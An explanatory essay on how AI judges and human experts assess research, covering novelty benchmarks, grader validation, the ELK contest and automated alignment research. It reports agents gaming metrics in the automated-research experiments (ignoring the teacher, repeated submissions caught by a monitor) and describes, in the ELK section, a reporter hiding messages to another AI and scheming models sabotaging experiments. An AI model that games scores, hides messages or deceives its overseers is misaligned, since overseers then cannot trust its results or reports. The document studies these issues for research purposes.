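AI judges are worse at assessing novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, a collection of 1,434 research questions that an AI model reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each paper and proposed five questions of their own. Two AI judges then compared how non-obvious the questions were, without knowing which came from the papers. Two human experts did the same for a sample of 50 cases.

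| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with an AI judge only 22% to 40% of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement between an expert and an AI judge was close to zero (a kappa of 0.03 to 0.06), so the judges weren't systematically choosing the questions that experts disliked. They favoured the AI's questions overall, and their individual verdicts were almost no help in predicting an expert's. The experts' agreement with each other was also low, with a kappa of only about 0.21.

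The AI judges' preference is partly a result of the scoring rule. For these judges, RQ-Bench compares the highest of the AI's five scores with the one score for the authors' question. If all six questions were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, the AI would win five times out of six (83%). In side-by-side comparisons across the whole benchmark, Gemini gave GPT-5.5 the win 79% of the time. The experts' preference is more convincing because they preferred the authors' question even to the best of the AI's five.

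Separate evidence suggests that AI judges favour AI ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 9 without this best-of-five rule. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36.

The experts in the RQ-Bench study complained that many AI questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had the AI judges score breadth directly, both found the authors' question broader in more than 80% of the 50 cases. Adding one criterion to the rubric can therefore change which side wins. Sinhahajari and colleagues report that these verdicts matched the first expert's views on non-obviousness 72% to 76% of the time. A judge that always chose the authors' question would have done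 slightly better, matching that expert 78% of the time.

### Grading the grader

A study can make an AI judge look reliable by asking people to approve its verdicts instead of giving their own. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DualGraph, an AI system that searches the web and writes research reports, which AI judges then scored. To check whether the scores were trustworthy, the researchers had five people read ten reports along with the AI judge's score and reasoning for each of 254 criteria, and mark each score "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

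They marked 97.5% of them reasonable. Shi and colleagues also report an agreement coefficient of 0.95 among the five people and conclude that the AI judge is reliable and consistent.

The first problem with the question is that people can call a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one. Someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 might well call the judge's 8 reasonable if it came with a sensible explanation, and might have said the same about a 5. Reading someone else's score first also tends to pull one's own opinion towards it, and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, especially when the task is repeated 254 times.

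The second problem is the coefficient, Gwet's AC1. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it assumes that little agreement is due to chance when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The five people agreed that most scores were acceptable, but they hardly ever agreed on which ones weren't. Only 32 of their 1,270 judgments were "unreasonable", and these were spread over 29 criteria. In at least 26 of the 29, only one of the five people objected. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several judges, is between 0.02 and 0.07.

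In other studies, people gave their own verdicts without seeing the AI judge's.

| Study | What people saw | Agreement between people and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | The replication and the rubric | F1 of 0.83 |
| Ma and colleagues | The proof and a marking scheme | Within a point 76.5% of the time |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two questions of unknown origin | Same verdict 22% to 40% of the time |
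| Bao and colleagues | A hypothesis they knew came from AI | Correlation of at most 0.35 |
| Shi and colleagues | The report and the AI's score and reasons | 97.5% "reasonable" |

The tasks differ so much that the table can't show how much of the 97.5% is due to the protocol. An experiment could measure this by having half the people grade the reports before seeing the AI's scores. An easier test would be to change some of the AI's scores by two or three points and alter its reasons to match. If people still marked nearly all the changed scores as reasonable, the original figure would be very weak evidence that the AI grades well.

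Showing a judge the answer also helps when its task is to check another judge's reasoning. Kong and colleagues used the small model gpt-oss-120b to decide whether a judge's reasons matched an expert's. On its own, the model recognised only 39% of invalid proofs. Given the expert's analysis, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but that figure measures how well it compares two texts, not how well it judges mathematics.

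### Judges trained on expert ratings

Another approach is to train an AI model on experts' verdicts. Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Existing AI models given the same hypotheses scored nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

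Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. On new pairs, the version for biology was right 69% of the time about novelty, 67% about probability of being true and 62% about feasibility. The version for social science got 64%, 67% and 62%. General-purpose AI models got 53% to 61% when asked to compare two hypotheses directly, but their answers changed when the question was reworded.

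The trained model's accuracy is higher than the 61% agreement Bao and colleagues calculate between independent reviewers. But the 61% comes from conference reviews of finished papers, and reviewing a paper is mostly a different kind of judgment from assessing a hypothesis about one's own work. The model might do worse on the conference papers, and independent reviewers might agree more or less often about the hypotheses.

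A model can also agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other without knowing anything that the reviewers collectively don't. Suppose each reviewer agrees with the majority view of their field on 73% of pairs, and reviewers depart from that view independently. Two reviewers will then agree with each other about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while a model that had learned the majority view perfectly would agree with a given reviewer 73% of the time.

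A trained model keeps the biases that its experts share, as a large panel does. In the survey, scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A model trained on those ratings will probably learn the same tendencies. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, but the model will probably not learn this bias, because seniority had no clear effect on the ratings used for training, which were novelty, feasibility and probability.

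A trained judge can also become biased by the mix of examples it learned from. Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, to their judge's training data. The judge became better at rejecting invalid proofs, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66% to 57%. Adding repaired proofs raised that share to 81%.

It also matters which question a model is trained to answer. Versions of Bao and colleagues' model trained only on novelty predicted feasibility slightly worse than a coin toss, so a funder who used one as a general measure of quality could easily choose impractical ideas. A trained model also continues to reflect the standards of the year in which researchers collected its ratings. Human ratings can drift for no good reason, but experts also change their standards because they have learned something, so a model that doesn't change will be more consistent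 but may gradually become less valid.

### Optimising for the judge

A judge that is accurate enough to compare existing work may be less reliable once developers use it to improve a system. The mildest such use is to generate several outputs and keep the one the judge rates best. When Ma and colleagues had their best AI judge choose among 16 proofs of each problem, experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 out of 7. The average was 4.62 when the choice was based on the experts' own grades, and 2.48 when it was made by a judge that could only mark proofs right or wrong.

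When a judge picks the best of many outputs, the winner's score also tends to overstate its quality. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of true quality and a random error that varies just as much. The best-scoring of 16 outputs will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one, but will appear 2.5 better. With 1,000 outputs, the true gain is about 2.3 and the apparent gain 4.6. A noisy judge can therefore still improve quality through selection, but its scores can't be used to report how good the selected outputs are.

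Using an AI judge for training is riskier, because a system can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores as good. In RQ-Bench, Sinhahajari and colleagues changed Gemini's instructions so that it wrote broader questions, and the AI judge's average score for originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. The experts agreed that the new questions were broader, though they still preferred the authors' questions. Training a system on this judge's scores could have pushed it back toward the narrow questions that experts had complained about.

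DualGraph's reports show how much a judge's scores can differ from results on a more demanding test. On one benchmark, where an AI judge rates general qualities, DualGraph running on GPT-4.1 scored 99.99 out of 100 for depth and 99.98 for breadth. On another, with detailed rubrics based on expert reports, it scored 34 for finding the relevant facts. DualGraph decides when to stop searching by having a model score its outline for depth, breadth and several other qualities that the first benchmark also measures. This overlap may have helped it a little, but OpenAI's system scored 98 for depth, so the judge's scoring was probably just lenient.

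Developers can make a judge harder to exploit. The agents in PaperBench never saw the rubrics, and a monitor searched their logs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, which led to 10 of 646 runs being disqualified. Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts also helps. Kong and colleagues' judge rejected 67% of invalid proofs when it was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and 72% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. This worked because experts had already found the errors in those proofs. A new research idea has no such analysis to compare with, so developers would need to keep collecting expert ratings of whatever the trained system produces.

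## Judging alignment research

An AI judge can only be as good as the expert verdicts used to train or test it. Such verdicts are hard to get in alignment research because much of the field concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can yet try out the proposals.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes much of alignment research as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. Another is measurement. Developers can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests. Two researchers can then agree that a method raises the honesty score but disagree about whether it is progress, because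 one may expect the honesty to carry over to more capable models while the other expects those models to recognise the tests.

### A prize for getting a model to report what it knows

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then led by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI model to report what it knows. *Consider trying the ELK contest* illustrates the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, but a robber could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

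ARC imagined a first model, the predictor, that forecasts what the camera will show and may understand that someone has tampered with it. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions. People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

- A direct translator reports what the predictor knows.
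- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

They give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the translator.

The judges tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entry qualified for $5,000 if the counterexamples already published didn't defeat it, even if the judges could defeat it with a new one. An idea that was new to ARC could earn $50,000 if it seemed "sufficiently promising" or if defeating it required a new idea. ARC could add counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to survive those too.

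This rule leaves judges much less discretion than asking them whether a proposal is good, because to reject an entry, they must point to a specific failure that the entrant can examine. Survival is only weak evidence that an entry is sound, since the judges may not have thought of the right counterexample yet.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. In the first round, which covered 30 of the proposals, ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

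The judges had the most discretion over whether a counterexample was new. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides messages to the other AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick would essentially always be available, so proposals that it defeated got only a $1,000 honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick, for example by allowing only very short answers. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hid its messages in the content of its answers, such as made-up details about the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded these entrants prizes. Another judge could have treated both as the same counterexample and given the second group only honourable mentions too.

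ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and had no plans to correct mistakes. It also warned that failing to win a prize didn't reliably mean an idea lacked value.

In the comments on the results, an entrant with an honourable mention argued that no known counterexample defeated the proposal. A judge defended the verdict, then admitted misremembering the entry, and several replies later realised that the discussion had been about a different submission by the same person. The judge now found the proposal more promising than those that hidden messages defeat, and sketched another possible counterexample, similar to an existing one but not yet worked out in detail. The entrant could challenge the verdict only because ARC had published its reasons, whereas members of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council didn't have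 to publish theirs.

### Is checking easier than producing?

If people can check alignment proposals much more easily than they can produce them, AI systems could write thousands and people could keep the good ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that this would work because he thinks people can't reliably tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. If he is right, training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce convincing arguments, whether or not they are sound, so that approval is no reason to trust the AI's conclusions.

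In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues from experience that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. For example, a customer who could never design a better product can often tell which of two products works. He agrees in the same post that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, so he isn't generally optimistic about AI.

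In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues against the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. People often support the principle by citing NP, which is roughly the class of computer science problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many of these problems seem hard to solve, but the class includes only problems with easy checking, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

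One reply is that a buyer doesn't have to check arbitrary programs. A buyer who wants a program that stops can reject one that is too complicated to understand and ask for a simpler one. An alignment researcher could similarly reject any proposal that the AI can't explain. This answers the example about programs well, because many simple programs stop. It works for alignment only if at least one adequate solution is simple enough for people to check, and nobody knows whether one is.

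Wentworth's more important objection is that people can't check all the properties that matter. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests that much of his disagreement with Christiano stems from different views of how easy checking generally is. Buyers fail to notice flaws in everyday products, and Wentworth thinks a single hidden flaw could make an AI system deadly. Such a flaw might be a tendency to deceive people strategically, or a concept of "human" that stops matching ours in new situations.

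Critics respond that Christiano's claim is comparative, so a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair reading of "easier", but evaluation may be easier than building and still not be reliable enough to act on. If sound proposals are rare, most of the ones even a good reviewer accepts can be flawed, as with AI judges of proofs. The reviewer would still make sound proposals much easier to find, but acting on an accepted proposal would usually be a mistake.

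ARC's contest supports both sides. The judges assessed 197 proposals in a few months even though nobody had found a complete solution, so finding flaws was evidently easier than solving the problem. But ARC could not have confirmed a correct solution by looking for counterexamples, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Joe Carlsmith tries to get around the problem by separating two kinds of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that empirical alignment research, which involves running experiments on models, is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, which relies mostly on argument. His plan has three steps:

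1. Automate the empirical work first, because people can judge it better.
2. Use it to improve ways of evaluating other research, such as tools for understanding a model's reasoning or methods for supervising AI on hard tasks.
3. Use those improved methods to evaluate automated conceptual research.

Carlsmith adds that the plan becomes harder if the AI is scheming (deliberately hiding its aims), because it could then sabotage the experiments.

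A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that alignment can keep up with AI capabilities. The commenter argues that developers can eventually measure progress in capabilities by revenue or industrial output, and can usually recover from a failed attempt, but have to measure progress in alignment by human judgment and may not get a second chance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no AI is scheming, automated research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and so produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

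Carlsmith's first step is the most secure, because people can repeat an experiment. The third is the most doubtful, because it requires evidence that an evaluation method still works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Alignment research scored by a metric

Two recent experiments are about the first step. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem meant to resemble people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its imperfect teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

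PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Here the best possible score is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, which took 800 combined hours of work and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). But *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems.

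Even though the agents' work was scored, people had to decide what counted as a solution. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess to see which programs worked. Both tricks raised the score, but the researchers disqualified them because neither involved learning from a weak teacher. Ignoring the teacher was an easy case to judge, but agents could also make unlimited submissions and keep the luckiest run, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary trial and error.

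Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and prejudice, in small models. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these results. A method that closes 80%, 70% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50%, but its geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean therefore prevents a large gain on one benchmark from hiding a failure on another. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

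For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could see their scores and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it, although their methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. A fairer test of human judgment compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally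 well, so human guidance at the start added little for problems with a clear score.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this kind of test, which carries the usual risk of training against a model judge.

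Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. These experiments support that claim for faults with good benchmarks, but researchers still have to decide whether a benchmark measures the fault they care about. That decision involves about as much discretion as grading the ideas would.

### Alignment proposals graded by experts

When experts grade the ideas directly, they agree much less. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

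Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which they attribute to discussion combined with selecting for confidence. But across all preferences, discussion didn't increase agreement between pairs. Similarly, the mock grant panels described earlier reached more agreement within each panel but not between panels. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be due to chance, because it is based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

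If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 68% corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, similar to that of the NeurIPS committees. But the pairs were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of their preferences after discussion. For the rest, one pair's verdict did not help predict the other's.

The researchers may have disagreed because they had too little time. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. But reviewers in the 2024 study of research ideas in language processing took about half an hour and didn't agree much more. Some of the disagreements in *TASTE* came from misreading a proposal, which more time might fix, but others were about whether a technique would work.

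Baig and colleagues tested AI judges on 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these verdicts. In August 2026 the best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most other models were close to chance. Fable 5 agreed with 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, partly because AI judges tended to reward a proposal for answering its question closely, which the instructions had told researchers not to focus on. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even a judge that matched the researchers perfectly might be wrong about which experiments were worth running.

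Grading arguments seems to produce more agreement than grading proposals. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, collected 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Judges only have to decide how good an argument is, not whether the position it argues against is true. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* lists seven criteria, including an argument's strength and correctness, how central its target is to the position, and how much "dead weight" it contains.

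One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and others independently rated some of them. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators used the experts' agreement to estimate that even an ideal judge would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the human ratings.

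That ceiling is high for research judgments, and the detailed criteria probably helped. But the raters were close collaborators who had discussed their large disagreements, so outsiders might agree with them less. An AI that scores well has mainly learned to predict Cooper's ratings. Using those ratings as the standard is reasonable if Cooper is a good judge, but it makes one person the resolver for almost the whole dataset.

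### Asking staff whether a model can do their job

AI companies also have to judge whether a model could do research in general, because a model that can automate AI development may require stronger safeguards. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

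The survey asked employees whether modest improvements to the software and tools around Opus 4.6 could, within three months, make it a "drop-in" replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's term for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate these jobs. From this it argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low.

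METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, coarse question and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample size alone leaves a lot of uncertainty, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

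The question would be flawed even with a larger sample, because employees have to give a forecast about improvements that nobody has made yet and decide for themselves what counts as "modest". They also have to combine many abilities into one verdict, so an employee who thinks the model can do 90% of a junior researcher's work, but can't be trusted with the rest, should answer no, just like one who finds it useless. METR makes a related objection to Anthropic's argument, arguing that AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace anyone.

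Anthropic employees know the job and use the model every day, which gives them evidence that outsiders lack. But they work for the company whose safeguards and release plans depend on their answers. To reduce the effect of this conflict of interest, Anthropic could give the model and some new employees the same assignments, and have researchers grade the results without knowing who did the work. This would take longer than a survey, but it would base the assessment on the model's work rather than on a guess about its abilities.

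Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about later models. It judged Claude Mythos 5, which it called its most capable model so far, to be well below the level of its human engineers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it judged that model well below its researchers and engineers, and found that the speed-up in its own AI research was in line with existing trends. It said in both cases that METR's external testing was consistent with its assessment. Whether a model is "well below" a researcher still depends on which parts of the job count most, because an agent that beats experienced researchers at reducing a measured fault can still be a poor judge of which faults to study.

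Anthropic also sets the thresholds. In August 2026 it replaced its simple definitions of risk thresholds with more detailed ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording on automated AI research acceptable but harder to parse. Mowshowitz expects the company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.
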